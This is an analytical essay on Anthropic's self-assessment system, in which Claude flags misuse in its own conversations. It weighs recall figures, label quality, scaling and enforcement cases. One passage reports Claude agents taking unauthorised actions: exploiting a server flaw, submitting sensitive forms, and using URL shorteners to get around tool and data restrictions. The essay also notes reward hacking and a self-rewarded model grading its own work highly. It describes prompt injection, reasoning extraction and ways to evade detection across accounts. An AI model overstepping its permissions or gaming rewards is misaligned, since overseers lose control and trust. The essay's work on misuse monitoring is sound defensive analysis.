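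The risk would be much greater if a model's verdict on its own answer became the reward for that answer. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, tried this with Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model. The model scored each of its answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and training used that score as the reward. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same 2,400 prompts in the same order, yet the resulting models all differed somewhat. Some claimed human-like feelings, one wrote like a Party loyalist, and another said its own draft deserved full marks. Zhong calls this mostly a toy project, and a larger model with clear criteria might behave better.

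Self-assessment avoids this loop because the teacher's labels determine the reward, and the reward is for the report, not the answer. OpenAI keeps a similar separation when it trains models to confess to misconduct. The separation would end if Anthropic penalised Claude for answers that its own reports had flagged. Claude could then avoid the penalty by answering more safely or by writing milder reports, and milder reports would no longer be a useful way to find misuse.

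A direct test would give the same requests to Claude before and after the training, without the hidden instruction, and compare how often it refuses harmful and harmless ones. The sample would have to be large. If the training doubled the refusal rate on harmless requests from 0.05% to 0.1%, a test with 10,000 of them would show about 5 refusals before and 10 after, which could easily be chance. With 100,000, it would show about 50 and 100, a clear difference. 凤凰网 reports that the mask is meant to keep Claude from learning bad behaviour, but mentions no comparison of this kind. The argument that the training doesn't change Claude's answers therefore rests on the design of the loss, which is uncertain for the reinforcement learning stage.

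## How accurate the reports are, and against what standard

Claude learns to write its reports by copying a stronger model's labels, and Anthropic tests them in much the same way, against a stronger prompted classifier. Zhang and colleagues report that, at a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that this classifier flags and 94% of the high-priority ones.

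Most of the conversations that self-assessment misses are less urgent, because it flags 94% of the high-priority conversations the classifier flags and 78% of all those the classifier flags. Suppose the classifier flags 1,000 conversations, 200 of them high priority. Self-assessment would flag 188 of the 200 and 592 of the other 800 (74%), so 12 of its 220 misses would be high priority. If 500 of the 1,000 were high priority, 30 of the 220 misses would be.

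### How often a flag is right

Assume for now that the classifier's labels are correct. Among a million conversations of which 0.1% are harmful, self-assessment flags 780 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its 10,770 flags are right. In general, if r is the recall, f the false-positive rate and π the share of conversations that are harmful, the share of flags that are right is

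rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

| Share of conversations that are harmful | Harmful ones flagged | Harmless ones flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 78 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 780 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 1% | 7,800 | 9,900 | 44% |

Every row uses the same detector, so a flag always multiplies the odds that a conversation is harmful by 78 (the recall of 78% divided by the false-positive rate of 1%), but the odds before the flag differ from row to row. It isn't clear which row is closest to Claude's real traffic, because Anthropic gives no broad figures for how common misuse is.

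The 1% false alarm rate is an average, and some groups of users may face a much higher rate. Suppose 2% of harmless conversations come from security professionals, whose legitimate work can resemble an attack, and self-assessment flags a fifth of those conversations. An overall rate of 1% would then mean a rate of about 0.6% for everyone else, and the professionals would account for 40% of all false alarms.

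It also matters whether the 1% applies to each report or each conversation, because Claude writes a report after every response. If each report on a harmless conversation had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, a ten-response conversation would have a 9.6% chance of at least one, and a 50-step agent session would have a 39% chance. The real figures would be lower, since successive reports cover mostly the same text and Claude will tend to judge it the same way each time. But a system that acts on any flag in a long session will still have more false alarms than one that uses only the last report.

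### Why a score is more useful than a flag

Suppose a model flags 10,770 conversations a day, 780 of them harmful, and Anthropic's reviewers can read only 500. If they have only yes-or-no flags and pick at random, they will find about 36 harmful conversations. Now suppose each flag has a priority score, and 300 of the harmful conversations and 200 of the 9,990 false alarms score 7 or higher. If the reviewers start with the highest scores, they will find 300 harmful conversations, about eight times as many, even though recall and the overall false-positive rate haven't changed. Grouping flags by account can help them find more.

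For this purpose, the most useful accuracy figure would be the false-positive rate among high-priority flags. In the example it is 0.02%, one-fiftieth of the overall rate. High recall for urgent cases is much less useful if Claude also gives high scores to thousands of harmless conversations.

Scores also help in setting the threshold. In *LLM Classification Is Feature Engineering*, Pospisil (2026) complains that language models used as classifiers often return only a label, which makes it hard to trade missed cases against false alarms. Developers can look at the probability the model gave to the label, or ask the model how confident it is. Either number may not match the real chance that the label is right, but developers can still use it to set a threshold. They can sort harmless test conversations by the number and put the threshold where 1% of them lie above it.

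Reviewers may still want to know what a score of 10 means in practice. Pospisil's solution is to treat the model's output as one input to a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that converts a number into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βs)))

Here s is the score, and α and β come from fitting the formula to conversations with known labels. If the fit gave α = −9 and β = 1, a score of 7 would mean a 12% chance of real harm and a score of 10 would mean 73%. If harm then became ten times rarer, α would fall by about 2.3, and a score of 10 would mean only 21%. A language model can't make this correction by itself because, as Pospisil points out, it has no measure of how rare harm is in the traffic it receives. The formula also needs trustworthy labels, and the labels are the weak point of the 78% figure.

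### When the classifier is wrong

For the 78% and 94% figures, a conversation counts as harmful if the classifier flagged it, whether or not a person would have agreed. Zhang and colleagues mention no human labels in their summary of the results. The classifier is a reasonable reference because it is the stronger model and can label far more conversations than people could read. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* also supports using a general model as a judge, since some specialised products in its benchmark had detection rates close to zero even for harmful questions asked directly.

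But the classifier will make some mistakes, which can make the measured recall too high or too low. In each of these invented cases, the classifier flags 1,000 conversations and self-assessment flags 780 of them, so the measured recall is always 78%.

| The classifier's mistakes | Truly harmful conversations | Of these, self-assessment flags | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 780 | 78% |
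| 200 of its flags are false alarms, and self-assessment repeats only 20 of them | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| It misses 500 harmful conversations, and self-assessment misses them too | 1,500 | 780 | 52% |
| It misses 500 harmful conversations, but self-assessment catches 400 of them | 1,500 | 1,180 | 79% |

If Claude and the reference model both miss misuse in the same 500 conversations, the test counts them as 500 correct verdicts of "harmless". Anthropic says its classifiers are Claude models, so the reference model is probably one too, which makes shared mistakes more likely. If the reference model also labelled Claude's training examples, the test mainly measures how well Claude has learned to copy its labels.

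When self-assessment catches harm that the classifier missed, the test counts the correct flag as a false positive. Suppose the test includes 100,000 conversations that the classifier left unflagged. If the threshold is set for a measured false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flags 1,000 of them. If 400 of those flags are correct, the true false-positive rate is 0.6%, and Anthropic has set the threshold more strictly than it needed to. This could happen in practice, since Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

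There is also some evidence that prompted classifiers raise false alarms. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that a prompted Claude Sonnet 5 had flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read 92 of the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. Testers' traffic is unusual, and many of the flagged requests may well have looked dangerous. But a classifier can still misjudge the person when the text does look dangerous, and a test that treats its flags as the correct answers would penalize a detector that judged the person correctly.

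### Checking the labels by hand

Reviewers could find some of these errors with fairly little effort by reading conversations on which the two models disagree. In the million conversations above, self-assessment flags 9,990 that the classifier does not. If reviewers read a random 300 of these and found 15 harmful, then about 500 of the 9,990 would probably be harmful. The classifier would then have missed a third of the 1,500 or so harmful conversations known so far. Reading the 220 conversations that only the classifier flagged would show how many were harmful ones that self-assessment missed.

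Errors that both models make are much harder to find. Neither model flagged about 989,000 of the million conversations. If reviewers read 3,000 of these and found nothing harmful, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.1% are harmful, which still allows for almost 1,000 missed conversations, as many as the classifier flagged in total. Reviewers can do better by searching where they have reason to expect harm, such as in the older conversations of accounts that Anthropic later banned for other reasons.

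Specialists outside Anthropic can sometimes provide a better standard. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency in charge of the country's nuclear warheads, spent a year attacking Claude in tests and listed indicators that a conversation may be about building a weapon. Anthropic used this material to train and test the classifier. However, the test prompts were synthetic and covered a single kind of harm. Few other areas have an agency with comparable knowledge, and no outside body could supply labels for everything in the Usage Policy.

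Human reviewers also need to agree on what counts as misuse. In self-assessment, a request for ransomware counts even if Claude refuses it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) instructs some monitors to judge the assistant's actions rather than how malicious the requests are, so they should label a conversation harmless if the assistant refuses to write ransomware. Two monitors could disagree about every refusal and each be right under its own definition, so a recall of 78% under one definition can't be compared with a recall under the other.

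### What a full result would report

*Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), general advice on testing that Anthropic published four weeks after the post on self-assessment, says that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The advice is about tests of a model's behaviour, which check whether the model did the right thing with a given input. A test of a detector has to check whether its report on a given conversation was right, and agreement with a classifier shows this only as far as the classifier is right.

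Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for a grant programme on how AI affects users' wellbeing, is more specific. It asks researchers to state exactly what counts as a pass or a fail, to note gaps in the evidence, and to count both harmful answers and needless refusals as failures. Zhang and colleagues do well on the last point because they report both misses and false alarms, the equivalent failures for a detector. They also name the reference standard in the same sentence as the result. The separate figure for high-priority conversations is helpful too, because the severity of misses matters more than their number.

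The size of the test matters as well. Neither the summary by Zhang and colleagues nor the article in 凤凰网 says how many conversations the test covered. With n flagged conversations, the 95% margin of error on the recall is about

1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 / n)

or 8 percentage points for 100 conversations and 2.6 points for 1,000. The high-priority figure rests on fewer cases. If it were 47 out of 50, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 98%. For the false-positive rate, a test on 1,000 harmless conversations would leave a range of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%, and at a base rate of 0.1% that would put the share of correct flags anywhere between about 4% and 14%.

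The origin of the conversations could matter even more than their number. If the harmless ones resemble Claude's training pairs, each written to look like a violation, 1% is an impressive result and the rate in ordinary traffic should be lower. If they are a random sample of ordinary traffic, most are easy to recognise as harmless, and the 1% is weak evidence of how Claude handles the difficult ones. The mix of harms affects recall similarly, since crude requests are easier to detect than patient fraud.

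*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends publishing enough for others to understand, trust and responsibly use a result. For self-assessment, that would include the size and source of the test set, the classifier's error rate against human labels, and separate false-positive rates for groups such as security researchers.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) proposes asking what researchers measured in a safety test and what claims that supports. The researchers who tested Claude's self-assessment measured its agreement with a stronger classifier. Their result supports the claim that self-assessment can replace much of that classifier's work, but not that it catches 78% of misuse. Readers can easily confuse the two claims. For example, 凤凰网 reported that the system had caught 78% of potentially violating conversations,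 without mentioning the classifier.

### Outside checks

No outside group appears to have replicated the result as of early December 2026. Replication would be difficult because outsiders don't have Anthropic's exact hidden instruction or its labelled conversations. They could run an approximate version by adding a similar instruction to the end of test conversations with a public Claude model. The misuse monitoring benchmark would be a good starting point because its researchers publish their monitor prompts and built it on Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI institute. Two of the benchmark's three main set-ups also give the monitor the whole conversation so far, as self-assessment does. This approximate test would measure how well Claude responds to a similar prompt, which may differ from how well Anthropic's own system works.

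O'Shei argues that a business relying only on this kind of self-assessment has no independent layer of verification. Someone with access to Anthropic's internal data could check the self-assessments' accuracy properly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published the day before the post on self-assessment, announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. An evaluator with such access could draw a random sample of real conversations, have specialists label them without seeing either model's verdict, and publish the error rates without revealing what any user wrote.

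## Whether it improves with stronger models and catches unfamiliar harms

Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment gets better as Claude becomes more capable, and that it helps Anthropic find emergent harms, meaning kinds of misuse that nobody built the existing detectors to look for. If both claims are true, Anthropic gets a better detector with each new model and depends less on guessing how people will misuse Claude next.

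### Four model sizes

The main evidence on scaling is a comparison of four models, labelled XS, S, M and L. 凤凰网 reports that, at a 1% false-positive rate, recall was about 16% for the smallest model, 44% and 53% for the two middle models, and 96% for the largest.

The strict limit on false alarms makes the small models look worse than they are. Suppose each model gives every conversation a suspicion score, and the scores of harmful and harmless conversations form two bell curves of the same width. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is

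d = Φ⁻¹(recall) − Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1). The reported recall gives d, and d gives a rough estimate of recall at other false-positive rates.

| Model | Reported recall at 1% false positives | Distance d | Estimated recall at 10% | Estimated recall at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XS | 16% | 1.3 | 52% | 4% |
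| S | 44% | 2.2 | 81% | 18% |
| M | 53% | 2.4 | 87% | 25% |
| L | 96% | 4.1 | 99.7% | 84% |

Anthropic has too much traffic to tolerate false alarms on 10% of harmless conversations. At that rate, even S would be a useful detector, but under a strict limit on false alarms, the largest model detects misuse far better than the others.

The improvement is also uneven. The step from M to L adds 1.7, more than the other two steps combined. L may be many times larger than M, or it may differ in some other way, such as how well the training settings suited it. 凤凰网 gives the labels but no parameter counts, so nobody can fit a curve to these four points to predict how the next model will do.

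The gap between 16% and 96% is much too large to be chance unless the test was tiny. The 9-point gap between S and M is less certain. It could easily be noise if the test had 100 harmful conversations, but would be a real difference if it had 1,000. So the comparison is good evidence that the largest model is a much better judge than the smallest, but little evidence of how fast recall rises in between.

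### Why the largest model scores 96% and Fable 5 scores 78%

The 96% figure and the 78% for Fable 5 may not be comparable, so the difference may not show an improvement. According to 凤凰网, the 78% comes from a sample of real Fable 5 traffic. The article doesn't say which conversations the size comparison used, who labelled them, or whether L is Fable 5 or another model.

A different mix of conversations could explain the whole gap. Suppose a detector catches 98% of blatant misuse and 58% of subtle misuse. If 95% of the harmful conversations in a test are blatant, its recall is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 58% = 96%. If only half are blatant, its recall falls to 78%. Synthetic conversations are probably more blatant on average than conversations with someone trying to avoid a ban.

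The labels could also explain some of the difference. If the size comparison used labels from the teacher that Claude had learned to copy, and the Fable 5 test used labels from a different classifier, agreement should be higher in the size comparison. If L is larger than Fable 5, some of the difference could be a real effect of scale.

### Stronger models get harder conversations

Comparing models on one fixed set of conversations shows whether they have become better judges. In real use, though, people bring longer and more complicated tasks to a more capable model, and an attack spread over hundreds of steps by an agent is harder to recognise than a request for a phishing email. Recall on real traffic could therefore stay flat even if each model judges better than the last. The most useful evidence would come from repeating the Fable 5 test on later models, with fresh traffic and labels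 of the same quality.

Zhang and colleagues expect the method to improve with stronger models because the model that had the conversation also assesses it. A prompted classifier would improve too if Anthropic rebuilt it on each new model. But self-assessment always uses a judge as capable as the model in use, at little extra cost, although Anthropic still has to train each new model to write the reports.

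This also means that a weaker model will be worse at judging its own conversations. The sizes in the comparison may not match Anthropic's products, but if Anthropic's cheapest model performs like S, with a recall of 44%, it will miss more than half of the harmful conversations it takes part in. A model that fails to recognise a scam once will usually fail again, so the chance of at least one flag in ten such conversations will be lower than the 99.7% expected if misses were independent. Small models are less useful for a serious attack, which limits the damage, but a scammer who needs polite messages in Spanish doesn't need the best model. Anthropic could have a larger model check the small one's conversations, but the larger model couldn't reuse the small one's cache.

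### When the student catches up with the teacher

Agreement with a teacher is a sensible measure of progress as long as the student is clearly worse than the teacher. Suppose the teacher labels 95% of a set of difficult conversations correctly. If the teacher labels a conversation correctly with probability t, the student does so with probability s, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on a share ts + (1 − t)(1 − s) of the conversations. The first three rows below use this formula.

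| Student | Correct labels | Agreement with the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, makes its own mistakes | 80% | 77% |
| As good as the teacher, makes its own mistakes | 95% | 90.5% |
| Perfect | 100% | 95% |
| Exact copy of the teacher | 95% | 100% |

The rise from 77% to 90.5% reflects real improvement. But if 5% of the reference labels are wrong, a model that judges every case correctly will score 95%, below one that copies every label. A model can score above 95% only by repeating some of the labelling mistakes, so a higher score near the top of the scale can mean better judgement or more faithful copying. A recall of 96% may already be in that range, depending on how often the reference labels are wrong.

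If Anthropic replaces the teacher with a stronger one, it will have to retest the older models on the new labels, because otherwise a change in the labels could look like a change in the models. In its advice on testing, Anthropic also says that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model did better on a set of tests that someone built.

### General models against specialised detectors

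There is some independent evidence that detecting misuse takes general ability. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, from the French organisation CeSIA, tested detectors in January and February 2025 on a benchmark called BELLS. Its title refers to the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones. BELLS has 990 direct prompts, split equally between harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 versions of them disguised with jailbreaks. Some disguises only change the encoding, some wrap the request in a story, and some come from a program that rewrites a prompt until it works.

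The BELLS score gives 25% weight to detecting direct harmful prompts, 25% to detecting disguised ones, and 50% to avoiding false alarms on harmless direct prompts. General models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 beat the specialised products with only a one-line request to classify the prompt as harmful or benign. Two of the specialised products, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, detected none of the direct prompts in some of the most dangerous categories. LLM Guard did well against some elaborate jailbreaks but caught nothing when the researchers converted a request to base64, a standard way of encoding text. Some products also flagged a request for a hot chocolate recipe if it came in a jailbreak template, because they had learned to recognise jailbreaks rather than harmful requests.

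The best specialised product, NVIDIA's NeMo, was a general model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a long set of instructions. The researchers couldn't test Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are also specialised. So BELLS is evidence against detectors that understand language poorly, but it doesn't show that specialised training is a mistake. Self-assessment combines a strong general model with specialised training.

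BELLS is also a distant comparison because the general models judged single prompts, not long conversations, and all of them are now far out of date. The researchers could not plot detection against size because they didn't know how large most systems were. They also warn that a general model's result may reflect its developer's policies as well as its ability.

BELLS compared each model's verdict on a prompt with what the model did when it received the same prompt as a request. The two were inconsistent on about 30% of prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on more than half for Mistral Large and Grok-2. These inconsistencies include harmless prompts that a model refused and harmful ones it answered. A separate verdict can therefore add a lot of information beyond whether the model refused, at least for models of that period.

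### Leaving out a whole kind of harm

Anthropic's researchers tested whether Claude can recognise misuse it has not been trained to report. They removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, then tested Claude on the missing category. 凤凰网 reports that recall hardly fell and stayed at 80 to 90% or more for fraud, but it gives no figure for cyberattacks.

This choice is demanding in one respect, because both categories are large and varied. The fraud cases in Anthropic's September threat report, for example, include a network of fake dating apps, which has little in common with a fake bank message. If Claude had learned only a list of forbidden topics, removing a topic this large should have severely reduced its recall.

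凤凰网 leaves out details needed to judge how strong the result is. A model can get high recall by flagging everything to do with money, so the test needs harmless look-alikes, such as a bank's genuine warning about an unusual payment, and a separate false-positive rate for them. How the researchers separated the categories also matters. A phishing message that collects login codes is both fraud and a step in a cyberattack. If the researchers removed only the examples labelled "fraud", Claude could still have learned about phishing from those labelled "cyberattack".

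A model with no fraud examples might also flag a fraudulent conversation as harmful but put it in the wrong category, so an investigator searching by category would miss it. Something similar may happen in practice, since 凤凰网 reports that about a third of the flags from real traffic fall outside the existing rules. Some of those could be new kinds of misuse, and others false alarms.

### Why a probe might do worse

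A probe's weights, fixed in training, decide which of the model's activations count. Suppose just two activations matter, one for dangerous code and one for deceiving a victim. A developer trains a probe on malware and ordinary conversations, in which deception hardly varies, so the probe gives weight 4 to code and 0 to deception:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(4 × code + 0 × deception − 3)))

The probe gives a malware conversation with values of 1 and 0.2 a probability of 73%, and a romance scam with values of 0.1 and 1 a probability of 7%. The model has represented the scam's deception well, but the probe doesn't use that information. When Claude writes a report, it can use anything it has understood about the conversation.

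The probe may do better on real activations. If the model has a general signal for "this person intends harm", a probe trained on malware could learn that signal and detect fraud too. Only an experiment can settle this, and 凤凰网 reports no result for a probe trained without the same examples. It is therefore plausible that Claude has an advantage over probes on unfamiliar harms, but no reported result measures it.

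Probes can work very well when developers know what they are looking for. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking in real time. In reward hacking, a model cheats to get a high score instead of doing its task, and the researchers found a clear internal signal that accompanies the cheating. But somebody first had to name reward hacking as a problem and collect examples of it.

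### Harms Claude has never read about

The report-writing examples left out fraud, but Claude's general training had already contained many descriptions of scams, including news stories, court cases and advice to victims. Refusal training had also taught it to decline requests for help with scams. The experiment shows that Claude can apply the report format to a harm it had already learned about. It doesn't test a harm that is new to both Claude and its teacher.

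Many new schemes are old harms in an unfamiliar setting. For example, criminals might send fake refund notices in the name of a payment app that launched after Claude's training. Claude wouldn't know the app, but it would know what fake refund notices are for, and the fraud result makes it likely that Claude would flag them. A harm that depends on a new scientific discovery is much harder to detect, because the conversation may contain nothing that Claude knows to be dangerous.

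Other conduct is harmful only in light of a rule. Distillation can look like a long series of ordinary questions, and a model that hasn't been told about it has little reason to object to someone collecting good answers. Fraud and hacking are easier to recognize without specific training because almost every description of them presents them as wrong, so leaving distillation out of training would be a harder test.

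Rules also change after a model learns them. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November, months after the release of Fable 5, and the company says it will revise the policy as it learns of unanticipated risks. Some of the policy's requirements apply only to particular high-risk uses. Claude may correctly guess a new rule that follows from common ideas of harm, but it can't guess an arbitrary condition that Anthropic added later.

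A fairer test of unfamiliar harms would use schemes discovered after the model's training ended. Anthropic could keep the model's reports, wait until investigators discovered a new scheme by other means, and then check whether the model had flagged the early cases. Researchers would also not have to invent a harm that nobody has thought of.

### Naming authorised work

Sometimes Claude lacks a fact about the user, such as whether they have permission to look for weaknesses in a program. No amount of general knowledge can supply that fact, but a note in the hidden instruction can. Claude can trust the note more than a claim in the conversation because the user doesn't write the instruction. 凤凰网 calls Claude's accuracy with such notes excellent but gives no figure.

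Suppose the note names a mail server program. Claude should not flag a search for memory errors in its source code, and should flag an attack on a company's router. A request for a tool that finds mail servers across the internet and breaks into them is harder to judge. The program is the approved one, but the servers belong to other people, and permission to study the code doesn't include permission to break into them. A filter that only matched the program's name would let this request through. Cases like this test the option better than requests involving a completely different target.

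Notes like this could reduce false alarms considerably. If security professionals account for 40% of all false alarms, notes that removed half of theirs would cut the overall false-positive rate from 1% to 0.8%. A prompted classifier can read such notes with its usual compute, but a probe can't, so the probe's operator would have to retrain it or exempt the whole account.

An exemption for a researcher's account also makes the account more attractive to steal, because a thief who takes it over gets the exemption too. A note that covers one program for a limited time gives the thief much less, because Claude still reports everything else.

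## From a flag to an investigation

According to the 30 October article on 凤凰网, Anthropic's system collects the day's flags every night and groups them by organisation. It sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to the safety team, and people there decide what to do.

Anthropic worked this way long before self-assessment. *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an early account of its enforcement, describes a team that counted violations by user and customer. Rules and thresholds triggered automated actions or a review. People decided the edge cases and audited the automated systems. Self-assessment adds a label from the model, with a priority and a reason.

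### Why repeated flags are stronger evidence

Most single flags are false alarms if harmful conversations are rare, but several from the same account are much harder to explain by chance. Suppose an account has 200 harmless conversations a day and the false-positive rate is 1%. It can expect two false flags a day. If the errors are independent, the probability of ten or more is

P(X ≥ 10) = Σₖ₌₁₀²⁰⁰ C(200, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.00004

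or about one day in 25,000.

Suppose there are 100,000 accounts of this size, and that in 100 of them a tenth of the conversations are harmful. At a recall of 78%, each of those 100 accounts gets about 17 flags a day, so nearly all reach ten. About four harmless accounts also reach ten by chance. The reviewers therefore receive about 104 accounts, of which 96% are abusive. If they had picked single flags at random instead, fewer than 1% would have been on harmful conversations.

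For this purpose, the system should count conversations rather than reports, because a 50-step agent session could produce 50 reports about the same request.

### Errors that repeat

In reality, Claude's errors about the same user are correlated, because whatever made Claude misjudge the user once is usually still there in their next conversation. A security researcher, for example, may work with attack code all day. In the earlier example, security professionals account for 2% of harmless conversations, and Claude wrongly flags a fifth of theirs. A security professional who has 200 conversations a day would get about 40 false flags daily.

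| Where the false alarms fall | Harmless accounts on the list | Abusive accounts on the list | Share of the list that is abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly, on all accounts | 4 | 100 | 96% |
| Mostly on security professionals | About 2,000 | 100 | 5% |

The second list is 20 times as long, and most of the people on it work in computer security. Other customers could have the same problem. For example, a company that moderates a chat service might ask Claude to sort threats and abuse all day.

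Counting only high-priority flags helps with ordinary users. If a harmless conversation has a 0.02% chance of such a flag, an account with 200 conversations a day would get three in one day about once in 100,000 days. 凤凰网 doesn't say how many flags are enough to send an account to the safety team. Counting only high-priority flags helps less with security researchers, whose harmless work can look like serious misuse. For them, Anthropic can add a note about authorised work to the hidden instruction, or compare an account with its own past. If a researcher who normally gets 40 flags a day gets 90, the increase is more informative than the total.

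Grouping by organisation also works less well for very large customers. A company with 100,000 harmless conversations a day would get about 1,000 false flags, and that number would vary by about 30 in either direction by chance. One employee with 20 harmful conversations would add only 16 flags, too few to notice in the total. Reviewers would need to break the flags down by user or by kind of harm, which would make 16 ransomware flags from one person easy to see.

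An attacker can also spread 20 harmful conversations over 20 accounts, so that no account has more than one or two flags. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes three campaigns that used fraudulent accounts and proxy services to access Claude at scale while evading detection. The prompts differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus, so investigators can look for similar prompts across accounts as well as many flags in one account.

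### What the flags led to

In the largest case that 凤凰网 reports, self-assessment found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse in the traffic of a single API customer, a business that connects its own software to Claude. Anthropic submitted evidence to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that collects such reports. The 凤凰网 article of 31 October mentions action against an API customer in August, apparently the same one.

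Hash-matching, an older detection method, could miss a case like this. Anthropic uses it on its own services to compute a kind of fingerprint for each image a user uploads and compare it with those of known abuse images. Anthropic found and reported 859 images to NCMEC this way between April 2024 and March 2025. But hash-matching can't recognise a written request or an image that nobody has catalogued. Claude can judge the text of a conversation, so it can report both a request for abusive material and an attempt to disguise one.

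The two numbers are not comparable, because one counts images and the other counts violations. If the second number includes a report for every response, the number of conversations could be much smaller than 100,000. An API customer may also run an app with thousands of users, and 凤凰网 doesn't say whether the violations came from the company or from people who used its product. Anthropic's response should depend on which it was. It might close the account of a company that seeks out such material, but ask a company with abusive users to identify and remove them.

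In September, self-assessment led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code to write automated scripts for romance-investment scams. These scammers spend weeks or months gaining a victim's affection or trust, then persuade them to put money into a fake investment. The scripts let the group approach victims on a large scale.

Much of the code for such a scam may be ordinary. A script that sends messages on a schedule, keeps notes on each contact and drafts replies could belong to a sales team, and a malware classifier would find no malware in it. But if the notes record how lonely each contact is and how much savings they have, a model that understands the whole conversation has good reason to flag it. Grouping also helps, because reviewers can see the message scripts alongside a request from the same account for a fake trading page.

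Neither case appears to be in Anthropic's September threat report. The report covers operations Anthropic disrupted up to August, which excludes the September scam, and child abuse is not one of its seven areas of harm. It does describe fake dating apps, but that is a separate case of similar fraud. For now, the public evidence on both cases comes from Anthropic's own account, as relayed by 凤凰网.

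Self-assessment also caught attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning, which a competitor could use for distillation. A prompt like this is suspicious by itself, unlike a series of ordinary questions, so a report on one conversation can be enough to start an investigation.

Another group of flags concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions for an AI system into material the system will read. For example, an email might contain a line telling the recipient's AI assistant to forward all other messages to a stranger. In these cases the account holder may be the victim. A company that receives hundreds of these emails could have more flags than the person who sends them, and a list ranking organisations by number of flags would put the victim near the top. The reviewer has to read the explanation, and probably the conversation, to find out who attacked whom.

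The last group in 凤凰网's list is outside the definition of misuse. In some agent applications, Claude took actions the user had not authorised, and then reported them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes conduct of this kind. In one set of cases, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In others, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website or got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee. It also used URL-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. They came from tests and the company's own use of Claude, so they are not examples of what self-assessment found among customers.

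The useful response to these flags is to tell the customer what the agent did and to change the model or the tools it can use. A warning to the user would make no sense.

### What the other detectors missed

More than half of the organisations that self-assessment caught had set off none of Anthropic's other safeguards in the previous month, according to 凤凰网. This is the best public evidence that the method adds to the existing detectors rather than mostly repeating their alarms.

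凤凰网 doesn't say how many organisations there were, so "more than half" could mean 6 of 10 or 600 of 1,000. Some accounts may also have been less than a month old, so the lack of an alarm in the past month would cover a shorter period for them. 凤凰网 also doesn't link the figure to the individual cases. It mentions the child-abuse case and the scam right after saying that self-assessment found violations other tools had missed entirely, which suggests that both were among them, but it doesn't say which detectors had failed or why.

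It would also help to know how many abusive organisations the other detectors find that self-assessment misses, which the 55% figure doesn't show. Suppose self-assessment finds 100 abusive organisations, 45 of which other detectors had also flagged and 55 of which they had not. If those detectors find 200 organisations in total, self-assessment misses 155, and each method finds many that the other misses. If they find only 50 in total, self-assessment misses just 5, and the older detectors add much less.

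Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has also helped the company improve its other classifiers. Confirmed cases could help do this. Suppose reviewers confirm 500 scam conversations that a fraud classifier missed. Engineers can add them to its training data, along with harmless conversations about sales and dating, and retrain it. If the classifier is prompted, they can add a rule describing the new scheme. The updated classifier can then check for the scheme in real time, including on older models that don't run self-assessment.

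Human review matters in this step because unchecked flags would pass Claude's mistakes on to the other classifiers. If Claude tends to confuse security research with hacking, a classifier trained on its unchecked flags will learn the same confusion, and agreement between them will no longer be good evidence that either is right.

Improving the other classifiers should also reduce the share of organisations that only self-assessment finds. That share could fall from 55% to 30% because the older classifiers had improved, even if self-assessment worked as well as before.

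### A single serious message

Repeated flags are a poor test for some of the most urgent cases. A person who plans a shooting may mention it only once, so a system that waits for a pattern would be too slow. The system also needs a way to send a single very serious message straight to a reviewer.

*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases in which Anthropic voluntarily went to the police. On a Friday afternoon in August, a user claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man later said he had been joking. Six weeks after his messages, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and the next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged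 her messages, and a human review team read them and informed law enforcement. Deputies arrested her, and she was charged with a felony. According to the sheriff, she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

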